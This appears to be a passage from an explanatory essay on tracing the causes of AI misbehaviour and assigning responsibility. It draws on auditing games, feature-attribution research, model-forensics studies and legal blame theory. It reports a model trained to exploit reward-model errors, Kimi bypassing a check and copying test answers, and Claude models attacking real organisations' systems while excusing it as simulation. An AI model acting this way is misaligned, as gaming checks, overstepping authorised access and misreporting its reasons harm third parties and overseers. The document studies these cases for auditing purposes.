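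The five held-back errors matter because Haiku may have had two separate reasons to exploit the other 47. It had the general aim, but training had also directly rewarded it for exploiting each of those errors, so it might have done so even without the aim. A but-for test on one of them could therefore wrongly rule out the aim as a cause. Training had not directly rewarded Haiku for exploiting the five held-back errors. Haiku could still have been imitating the documents, some of which described language models exploiting the errors, but that doesn't explain why it exploited errors the documents never mentioned.

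Three of the four teams received a sample of the training data, and the teams' access to the model also varied. After a period of open investigation, the organisers showed them one of the odd behaviours and asked for its root cause, along with anything else the model did for the same reason. To win, a team had to attribute the behaviour to errors in reward models and list the 52 errors. Only the three teams with training data won. With only four teams, this is weak evidence about which kind of access matters most, and the researchers caution against drawing strong conclusions from it.

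The winners all found the small set of documents about reward models. They could then read the list of errors or ask Haiku about them. The fastest team needed one researcher working for 90 minutes. It used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into learned features, and looked for features that became active when the prompt described an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors". The researchers later found that searching the training data for text similar in meaning to the same prompt worked equally well, so the result was weaker evidence than it first seemed that the tool could extract a secret from the model.

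All three teams found a true cause, but mostly by noticing that some documents matched the behaviour. This was enough because the organisers already knew the cause and could check the teams' answers. In an ordinary audit, where nobody knows the cause in advance, such a match would only suggest a hypothesis.

A follow-up experiment came closer to proving what caused a given answer. When Haiku put chocolate in an omelette, a search of the training data for similar text found only more recipes. But while Haiku wrote the recipe, features for errors in reward models were active alongside those for cooking. The researchers switched the reward-model features off and on and concluded that they were "causally responsible" for the chocolate. This is good evidence that the features caused it, but weaker evidence that training documents about reward-model errors did, because the only link is that the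 features respond strongly to such text. Testing whether the documents caused it would require retraining the model without them, as Goodfire did with OLMo 2's preference pairs.

Later work has made these games larger. *AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, for an AI investigator to examine. But planted causes may be unusually easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed that training on a narrow subject leaves recognisable traces of that subject in a model's activations, even on the first few tokens of unrelated text. An auditor could find such a trace without learning why the model misbehaves. The games also give auditors little practice with redundant causes, since designers usually plant only one cause per model.

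### Features behind misaligned replies

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, looked inside two models at OpenAI for the causes of their misbehaviour. One had learned to give inaccurate health information and then also behaved badly on other subjects. The other sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it should not have.

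OpenAI's earlier method compared activations in a model before and after harmful training, then tested the features that had changed most. It needs two closely related models, and a feature can change a lot without affecting the behaviour. The new method needs only the misbehaving model. The researchers sample several replies to the same prompt and pair a bad one with a good one. For each reply, a feature with direction d gets the following score at each token of the prompt:

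score = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the activation at that token, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the reply's loss, which is lower when the reply is more likely. Like other attribution scores, this one estimates an ablation's effect with little compute. The effect here is the rise in loss under mean ablation. If the feature is 2 above its average and each unit lowers the loss by 0.5, the score is 1, so the reply would be about a third as likely with the feature at its average. The researchers average over tokens, subtract the good reply's score from the bad one's, and average again over pairs. They had 35 pairs for the first model and 148 for the second.

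Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend this method for estimating which features "actually caused a given completion". It improves on using the gradient alone, which also picks out features that could have produced the reply but were not active. However, both replies in a pair follow the same prompt, so the prompt's activations are identical and only the gradients differ. The replies themselves differ because the model sampled their tokens at random. A high score therefore supports the claim that the feature made the bad reply more likely, but not the claim that it determined which reply the model gave.

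To check the scores, they steered the models by adding features to the activations or subtracting them while the model wrote. They subtracted each of the top 100 features from the misbehaving model and added each one to a separate, well-behaved model. GPT-5 graded the new replies. Attribution found more features that changed the behaviour than comparing activations did, and the features it chose had a larger average effect.

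The same feature ranked first for both models. It is associated with words such as "outrage" and "unacceptable", and Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature. Steering towards it increased misalignment by 53% and unwanted endorsement by 40%, more than any other feature they tested, so adding the feature can produce the behaviour. Subtracting many of the top features reduced the behaviour, which is better evidence of what the misbehaving models' own replies depended on.

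Both steps could miss redundant features. Like the heads of an OR gate, these features may have slopes close to zero and so fall outside the top 100. Even if they made the top 100, steering with one at a time wouldn't reveal them. Dupre la Tour and Mossing warn that the estimate is poor where the response levels off and mention integrated gradients as a remedy, but they used the simpler score and steered with single features.

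### Confusion or intent

Knowing which feature or prompt led to an action doesn't show whether the model meant to do harm. *Model Incrimination*, an ICML 2026 paper, proposes a way to investigate this, which its researchers also call model forensics. A companion post, *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, defines an action as misaligned if the system knew it was violating the user's intent, and as a mistake if the system didn't realise it was causing harm.

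The researchers built six environments in which models do something worrying. They formed hypotheses about the causes by reading the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before acting, then tested each hypothesis's predictions by changing the prompt or the surroundings. Nobody had planted the causes, so the researchers had no known answer to check against and relied on agreement between independent experiments.

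In one case, Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, had to add an automatic check to a software library and save its work. Existing errors in the library blocked the save, and in 13% of runs Kimi bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors. If it did so to avoid effort, it should have bypassed the check less often when there were fewer errors, and it did. If it had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes have said that another worker in the same position need not fix the errors, but it never did. The researchers concluded that Kimi was avoiding work rather than confused.

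It is less certain whether Kimi knew that the user would object. A model hiding the bypass should prefer a narrow review that would miss it, but Kimi chose the narrow review no more often after cheating than after honest work. The researchers treat this as weak evidence that Kimi did not know, because it might have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice or been unwilling to cover up.

The same methods can also lead investigators to judge a model too generously. In another case, Kimi copied test answers into a prompt it was supposed to improve, but stopped when it had to write down after every turn whether it was at risk of doing so. The companion post takes this to mean that the original behaviour was poor judgement. But a model that knew it was cheating could also stop because someone might read the notes. The post warns that an edit may change more than the investigator intended.

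It also warns of redundancy, where a factor seems irrelevant until the investigator removes another one with it. The clearest example comes from a blog post by Aditya and Gerson, in which Kimi K2.5 had to improve an email to investors and discovered that the company's main client used its product for mass surveillance. It added a warning to the email in 65% of runs. Removing the ethically troubling content lowered the rate to 35%, and no other single change did nearly as much. The rate fell to about 3% only when Aditya and Gerson removed several motives together. Moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference on its own but lowered the rate once they had removed other motives, in one comparison from 18% to 13%. That effect is small. The joint removals are more convincing, and they show that the researchers checked for redundancy, at least in this case.

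A reader commenting on the post *Why Did My Model Do That?* questions the search for motives. The reader argues that in one of the post's environments, the rate of cheating depended on how the first few paragraphs of reasoning happened to turn out, and was about 80% after some openings and nearly zero after others. If so, a motive might explain why a model often cheats, but a chance opening would explain why it cheated in a particular run.

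### Thousands of small investigations

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of experiment with a program called CHIVE. CHIVE takes many prompts, which can come from real users, and samples 30 replies to each. One AI model picks out unexpected behaviour, and an investigating agent tries to explain it by editing the prompt, usually in 5 to 15 experiments. After each edit, CHIVE samples new replies and measures how often the behaviour occurs. A separate AI judge then scores how well the experiments support the explanation. In one case, Google's Gemma made a coding error because two parameters had misleading names.

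*Would this change your answer?* uses "explanation" to mean a claim about behaviour that such experiments can test. Such explanations do not cover the model's internal computation or its training data. CHIVE could therefore establish that a phrase in the prompt led to an error without showing why the model responds to the phrase that way.

CHIVE can easily miss redundant causes. The investigating agent could delete phrases two at a time, but ten suspicious phrases make 45 pairs, and the agent usually runs at most 15 experiments. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the written explanations to be incomplete or partly wrong, so they use only the measured result of each edit. That result remains correct even if something else would also have produced the behaviour.

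Karvonen and colleagues used these results to test three tools that read a model's activations. Claude Opus 4.8 predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour, either from the transcript alone or with help from one of the tools. None of the tools improved its predictions. Their output usually mentioned both the phrase and the behaviour, which were normally visible in the transcript already, but almost never the causal relation between them. The researchers recommend treating causal claims based on such tools as merely suggestive. They acknowledge that most of their cases were simple mistakes, and that the tools might be more useful for elaborate deception.

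### Four incidents without a root cause

In 2026, four Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises that should have had no internet connection. Anthropic first said the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It later withdrew this explanation, saying it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

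For the later assessment, Anthropic's researchers restarted the models partway through three of the incidents, after editing what they had seen:

| Model | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | signs that the systems were real | said they might be real in 88% of runs instead of about 11%, but continued about as often (around 45%) |
| Mythos 5 | a blunt statement that a system was live on the public internet | never continued by the same route, but looked for a simulated one in 22% of runs |
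| Mythos 5 | a reminder of the task's limits just before it acted | stopped in 90% of runs |
| Mythos 5 | the same reminder three turns earlier | stopped in 40% of runs |
| Opus 4.7 | evidence that the company was real | acted against it in about 67% of runs instead of 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | a notice that access was not permitted | acted against it in about 23% of runs |
| Internal research model | permission to abandon a broken task | gave up within four turns in every run |

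The three models seem to have had different reasons. Opus 4.7 already accepted that the company was real, and its actions depended on whether it thought it had permission. Mythos 5 went ahead because it was unsure whether the systems were real, rather than certain that they were. It did not need to be confident that they were simulated. Anthropic describes the model's reasoning as biased. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each piece of evidence alone, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems, but during the incident the model clearly judged the systems to be real for only 1% of its actions.

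The fading effect of the reminder led Anthropic to suspect momentum, meaning that the model continued partly because it had already started. Momentum could sustain the behaviour without the belief. The belief might have started the behaviour and then ceased to matter, in which case editing the evidence later would wrongly suggest that the belief was not a cause. Anthropic acknowledges that models restarted partway through may simply be continuing earlier misconduct. It also ran simulated versions from the beginning, where Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. In all of those runs, it described either the whole environment or the people in it as fake. This is consistent both with the belief having mattered and with the model making excuses.

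In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) went further in combining edits. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, where Mythos 5 had targeted real people in a similar incident. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its own work, each indicating that a target was a real person outside the exercise. With about four added, Mythos 5 usually said, if asked, that continuing would be harmful and out of scope, but it continued in every run even with all 16. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs. Because all 16 clues together failed to stop the model, it is unlikely that each failed only because others were missing. But they all concern the same belief, so the result doesn't rule out a different kind of backup cause, such as momentum.

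Anthropic's researchers also used activation-reading tools. In 19% of the actions where Mythos 5 referred to a simulation, these tools picked up signs that the systems were real. The researchers call this evidence weak, and Karvonen and colleagues' results support that caution.

### Should there be one root cause?

Anthropic also searched Mythos 5's training for the origin of the biased reasoning but "did not find a definitive root cause". Milder forms of this reasoning had appeared during reinforcement learning, for example when the model decided that a forbidden shortcut was acceptable because no test would detect it. Their rate did not rise as training went on, which Anthropic takes as a sign that training did not directly encourage them.

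That inference is weak because some tasks could have encouraged biased reasoning while others discouraged it, leaving the overall rate flat or falling. Anthropic did find a small group of flawed computer tasks in which Mythos 5 justified reckless acts by saying that the website was simulated, which was true. Anthropic has since fixed or removed many of these tasks, but newer models differ from Mythos 5 in other ways too, so their better behaviour doesn't show what the tasks contributed.

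The best evidence about training concerns tasks that Anthropic prepared but left out of the final Mythos 5's training. The tasks reward a model for accepting failure when it meets a legitimate obstacle, and Anthropic omitted them partly because they seemed to make the model lazy. Its researchers later continued training a copy saved midway through reinforcement learning, using a wider set of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, the saved copy averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 about 4.1 and the new version about 2.8. Anthropic now thinks that leaving the tasks out was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's misalignment. The comparison supports this as a claim about the model's general tendency, but it doesn't show that the new version would have behaved well in the incident.

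The incidents themselves probably had no single root cause. Anthropic believes they wouldn't have happened if the exercises had been properly isolated, so the faulty connection passes the but-for test. The internal model's willingness to give up suggests that the lack of an exit passes it too. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026) supports this with tests of seven other models, which tended to break the rules more often when the permitted route to a goal was permanently closed. As with the blackmail, these causes are compatible with an explanation from training.

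One set of documents gave Haiku its hidden aim, which makes a single origin for Mythos 5's biased reasoning more plausible. But OLMo 3's habit of giving in to users came from a pattern spread across its preference data, and several kinds of training might each have been enough to produce Mythos 5's reasoning. If so, a search for a root cause would find nothing, just as it would if it had missed the real cause.

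Anthropic could tell these possibilities apart by continuing training from the same saved copy in four ways: with all the original tasks, without the flawed computer tasks, without the tasks that reward cheating, and without either group. If only the last version reasoned better, the two groups would be redundant causes. If all four reasoned equally badly, the cause would have to lie elsewhere, perhaps before the copy was saved.

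## What a responsibility claim needs beyond a cause

If Anthropic ran this experiment and found the tasks behind Mythos 5's biased reasoning, it would know a cause, but not whether anyone was at fault. Courts have long treated cause and fault as separate questions, and one of their standard cases resembles the story of the two fires that each burn down a house.

### Two merging fires

According to Jacob Anderson, a railway engine started a fire in a bog near his Minnesota land in August 1918. The fire smouldered until 12 October, then flared up and burned his property shortly before one of that day's great fires arrived. The railway blamed fires of unknown origin. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway Co* (1920), the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld a verdict of $2,162.83 against the railway. The court held that a railway can't escape liability by showing that its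 fire joined another for which nobody was responsible, if its own fire was "a material element" in the destruction.

The court rejected the argument that the property would have burned anyway. A company that supplied one of fifty documents stating the same fact could similarly argue that its document had a leave-one-out effect of zero.

The textbook version simplifies the facts. On Anderson's main account, the bog fire did the damage before the other fire arrived, which would make this a case of preemption. He offered evidence that the railway's engines had started the other fires too.

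American courts came to call a cause like the railway's fire a "substantial factor". According to the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court in *Doull v. Foster* (2021), lawyers devised the phrase for the rare cases where two causes were each enough to produce the harm, but courts began to use it in ordinary negligence cases. The court explained that "substantial" can seem to require more than the but-for test, and that it can also lead jurors to punish serious carelessness without asking whether it made any difference. The court abandoned the phrase but kept it for now in cases about asbestos and other toxic substances, where it may be impossible to tell which exposure did the harm.

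In its place, the court adopted the approach of the latest Restatement of Torts, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute. Juries normally apply the but-for test. *COVID-19 and the Problem of Multiple Sufficient Causes* (Kohn, 2022) explains that if several acts would each have caused the harm alone at the same time, each counts as a factual cause. This rule resembles the NESS test, but it doesn't obviously cover a document that can teach a fact only together with 24 others. The Restatement also describes "causal sets", groups of conditions that bring about a harm together, and recognizes that such sets can compete. The Massachusetts court treats this idea as an aid to thinking, not as a separate test.

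### Fault, scope and damages

*Doull* shows why causation and fault need separate findings. A nurse practitioner failed to diagnose blood clots in a patient's lungs, and the patient later died. An expert testified that an earlier diagnosis would have made no difference. The jury found that the nurse had been negligent but that the negligence had not caused the death, so the nurse was not liable. By contrast, the railway in Anderson's case could be held liable without being at fault, because a Minnesota statute made railways liable for fires set by their engines.

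In a negligence case, the harm must also fall within the scope of liability, which covers only the kinds of harm whose risk made the conduct careless. Suppose a developer carelessly skips a test for privacy leaks, and the released model gives someone dangerous medical advice. The test would have delayed the release past the day of the conversation, so skipping it was a but-for cause of the advice. But skipping it was careless because of the risk of privacy leaks, so harm from the advice falls outside the scope of liability.

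Even a cause within the scope of liability doesn't settle what anyone owes. Sebok (2024), in *Damages*, describes a draft of the Restatement's rules for cases where a second event caused, or would have caused, the same loss:

| When the second event happens | It is also wrongful | It is innocent |
|---|---|---|
| At the same time | both wrongdoers can be liable | the draft takes no position |
| Later, before trial | the first wrongdoer pays for the whole loss | the first wrongdoer pays only for the loss up to that event |

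Sebok gives the example of a basketball player with five years left on a contract worth $1 million a year. A careless cyclist ends the player's career. A year later, just before the trial, a second event occurs that would have ended it anyway. The cyclist owes $1 million if the second event was natural and $5 million if it was a doctor's malpractice. The cyclist did the same thing in both versions, and Sebok sees no good reason for the difference in damages.

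The draft does not address simultaneous causes, which would matter for training data. If one supplier knowingly sold harmful documents and another innocently sold equivalent ones, both sets could be factual causes of the model's behaviour, but what the first supplier owed would still be unsettled.

### Blame as expected responsibility

Fault depends partly on what someone could have foreseen. Chockler and Halpern make this precise by defining a degree of blame:

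blame = sum over situations of (probability of the situation × degree of responsibility in it)

A person's degree of blame depends on the situations they considered possible before acting. For example, in a firing squad of ten, one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

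For an example with training data, imagine a supplier deciding whether to sell collection A to a developer that will also train on collection B, from another source. The supplier considers three situations possible:

| Situation | Probability | Responsibility of the sale for a harmful habit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither collection teaches the habit | 0.7 | 0 |
| Only A teaches it | 0.1 | 1 |
| Either collection is enough to teach it | 0.2 | 1/2 |

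The supplier's degree of blame is 0.7 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × ½ = 0.2. Suppose a routine test would have shown that A teaches the habit. That result would have ruled out the first situation and raised the probabilities of the other two to 1/3 and 2/3, making the degree of blame 2/3.

Which figure is right depends on whether the supplier should have run the test. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. Given what the doctor believed, the degree of blame is zero. A lawyer could argue that the doctor should have known, because the danger was well documented. The formula can't settle whether the doctor should have known, but it does show that this is where the two sides disagree.

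### Alternatives, costs and intention

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, compare an act with the other acts available. For each alternative, they calculate

blameworthiness = (probability of the outcome given the act − its probability given the alternative) × (1 − extra cost of the alternative / N)

and take the highest result, counting a negative difference or extra cost as zero. N is a number larger than any of the costs, and a smaller N gives cost more weight. The second factor is there because we don't usually blame someone for refusing to die to save another person, even if the sacrifice would certainly have worked.

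The probability of the habit is 0.3 with the supplier's sale and 0.2 without it. Ignoring cost, the supplier's blameworthiness is 0.1, or 1/3 if we assume the test result. If withholding the collection would have cost a fifth of N, both figures fall by a fifth. The developer, unlike the supplier, could leave out both collections, so its blameworthiness for using them is 0.3 with the same beliefs and 1 if we assume the test result.

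An awkward consequence of this measure is that everyone can have zero blameworthiness if they all expect the harm to happen anyway. If A's supplier is certain that B will teach the habit, selling A doesn't raise the probability of the habit, so the supplier's blameworthiness is zero. The same is true of B's supplier if it is certain that A will teach the habit. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a similar case in which fishermen deplete a stock, each expecting the others to overfish. They suggest judging the fishermen as a group, which could have acted differently, and then dividing the blame using Chockler and Halpern's measures. They leave the details to further research.

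"Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility" treats intention separately from blame. Roughly, someone intends an outcome if they would not have acted if the outcome would have been the same either way. Suppose Louis will profit from Rufus's death, and plants a bomb at the table where Rufus and Sibella are eating. He would still plant it if Sibella were sure to survive, but not if Rufus were sure to survive, so he intends only Rufus's death. Someone can still be to blame for an outcome they didn't intend. A developer that adds data to improve a model's coding, knowing that the data may also make it deceptive, doesn't intend the deception but may be blameworthy for it.

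### Beckers's definition for AI systems

Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, combines a test of causation with a test of belief. An agent who controls its action is responsible for an outcome if the action was a CNESS-cause of it and the agent believed that some alternative would have either

- made the outcome less likely, or
- left the outcome equally likely but made it less likely that the agent's own action would cause it.

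The second option deals with the two suppliers. Each could have avoided being a cause without making the habit more likely, so both are responsible even if each was certain that the other would sell. Beckers describes a firing squad in which all ten members fire live bullets, knowing that the prisoner will die whatever any one of them does. Beckers argues that it would be unacceptable if nobody were responsible.

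But the definition can still give that result for training data. If each collection adds 1 to a weight, and the habit appears whenever the weight is at least 1, neither collection is a CNESS-cause. The reason is the same as for the heads in the toy transformer, and it means that neither sale meets the causal condition. This is a serious problem for applying Beckers's definition to suppliers, because training works by adding changes to weights. Halpern's definition avoids the problem by treating the collections as a joint cause.

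Beckers uses "responsible" in a weaker sense than "blameworthy". Blame also depends on how bad the outcome was, what it prevented and what drawbacks the alternatives would have had.

### Why heads and documents can't be at fault

All three accounts require an agent with beliefs about what might happen, and the accounts of Beckers and of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also compare the agent's alternatives. An attention head has no beliefs or choices, since its input and weights determine its output. A document only supplies text during training. Either can be an actual cause, like the spark from the railway engine, but we can't ask what either should have known.

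*Who Gets Credit or Blame?* uses "accountability" to mean the difference a training stage made to a model's performance. Its formula has no term for what anyone knew or could have done. A high accountability score is a reason to question the people who ran the stage, but it doesn't show that they were careless.

An innocent cause doesn't excuse a careless one either. Kohn imagines a nursing-home resident who dies of COVID-19 after two exposures, each probably enough to infect her. One is from staff whom the home negligently left without protective equipment, and the other is from a fellow resident who can't understand the risk because of a brain injury. If courts refused liability whenever another sufficient cause was innocent, the home could escape liability by blaming the infection on the fellow resident. Similarly, a developer accused of poor testing shouldn't be able to escape responsibility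 by attributing the model's behaviour to an attention head.

Fault therefore has to lie with people or organisations that chose, checked or released something, and a claim of fault needs evidence about them as well as the model. Anthropic now thinks that leaving certain tasks out of Mythos 5's training was a mistake. The experiment behind this view took place after the incidents, so it can support a claim about what the omission caused, but not about what Anthropic knew when it made the decision. An investigator would need records from that time, including any warning signs and the evidence that the tasks made the model lazy, which was one of the drawbacks of including them. Chockler and Halpern note that different legal theories have relied on what people believed beforehand, what they should have believed and what they believed afterwards. Judging developers by what they believed afterwards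 would make almost any of them look more blameworthy after an incident.

### Could the model itself be responsible?

A whole model is a better candidate for responsibility than a head, because it can choose among actions and predict their results. Beckers proposes that an AI system controls any action that results from the correct operation of its program. Mythos 5 arguably meets the belief condition too. In the UK AI Security Institute's reruns, it carried on even though it usually admitted, when asked, that this would be harmful. It could also stop when told to. Most of us would readily call a person who behaved like this responsible.

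One objection is that this standard of control is very low, since a working chess program also controls its moves. Beckers assumes the standard for the definition and doesn't claim to offer a complete theory of moral responsibility. A stricter standard might require an agent to have helped choose its aims, whereas Mythos 5 got its aims from training. That doesn't settle the matter, because people don't choose their upbringing either. A more practical difficulty is that a model's statements may be poor evidence of what it believes, as Anthropic found with its first explanation of the incidents.

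The case against calling a model responsible is stronger when "responsible" means having to answer for the harm. A model can't pay compensation, and its developer decides whether to retrain or withdraw it. Calling the model responsible in Beckers's sense may still accurately describe how it acted. That doesn't reduce the developer's responsibility, because more than one party can be fully responsible for the same harm, as when two assassins shoot the same victim.

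### Diagnosis, remedy and accountability

People make responsibility claims for at least three purposes, and each purpose needs a different causal relation.

| Purpose | Example | What the evidence must show |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | These heads produced "Mary". | production, or dependence with other parts held fixed |
| Remedy | Removing these training pairs will make harmful replies rarer. | an effect that remains after the rest of the system has responded |
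| Accountability | This developer should answer for the attack. | an actual cause, together with knowledge and control |

Identifying the components that produce a behaviour may not be enough to change it. The name movers in GPT-2 supplied nearly all of Mary's lead, but removing them reduced that lead only slightly. An engineer who wanted to stop the model from answering "Mary" would have to deal with the other heads as well.

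A remedy can also work without any diagnosis, as when stories about well-behaved AIs made Claude's blackmail rarer.

For accountability, the but-for test is too strict, because two careless suppliers could each escape responsibility by showing that the other's carelessness would have caused the harm anyway. The cause must pass a test that handles redundancy. The party must also have been able to act differently and have known, or been in a position to know, about the risk. The law sometimes drops the knowledge requirement, as Minnesota did for railways. Beckers notes that a captain answers for everything that happens on the ship, even without having caused it. Anyone who relies on a rule like this should say so, since it makes a developer answerable because of its position rather than any wrongdoing.

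### Do audits need only remedies?

If an audit's only purpose is to stop a model from misbehaving again, auditors need to know only which changes will work, and they can test this by making a change and measuring the result. Analysing actual causation would add little except arguments about switches and contingency sets, which depend on the choice of variables and can take exponential time to settle. This is a good reason to skip the analysis when a developer is privately fixing its own model. If retraining without a dataset removes a harmful behaviour and does no other damage, the engineers needn't decide whether the dataset was a separate cause or part of a joint one.

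The usual reply is that warnings, blame and disclosure concern what happened, and disclosure is the clearest case. Anthropic made a claim about the past when it said that its models had attacked real organisations because the models believed the targets were simulated. Better network isolation could have prevented every further attack even if that explanation was false. The affected organisations have an interest in an accurate account even if nothing similar happens again.

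Blaming someone for an outcome requires a finding of actual causation, but blaming them for their conduct does not. A regulator can penalise a developer for skipping a required test whether or not any harm followed, much as we can condemn an assassin whose bullet arrives too late. But blaming the developer for a particular attack requires showing that the skipped test was among the attack's causes, just as the nurse's negligence in *Doull* wasn't enough for liability.

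The reply is weaker for warnings. Suppose a developer trains a model on two datasets, either of which is enough to teach it a harmful habit. The developer removes one, sees no change and reports that the removed dataset is harmless. A second developer then trains a model on that dataset alone, and the model learns the habit. The report was misleading, but the second developer needed to know what the dataset can do on its own, not what had caused the first model's behaviour. The first developer could have tested this by training a model without the other dataset.
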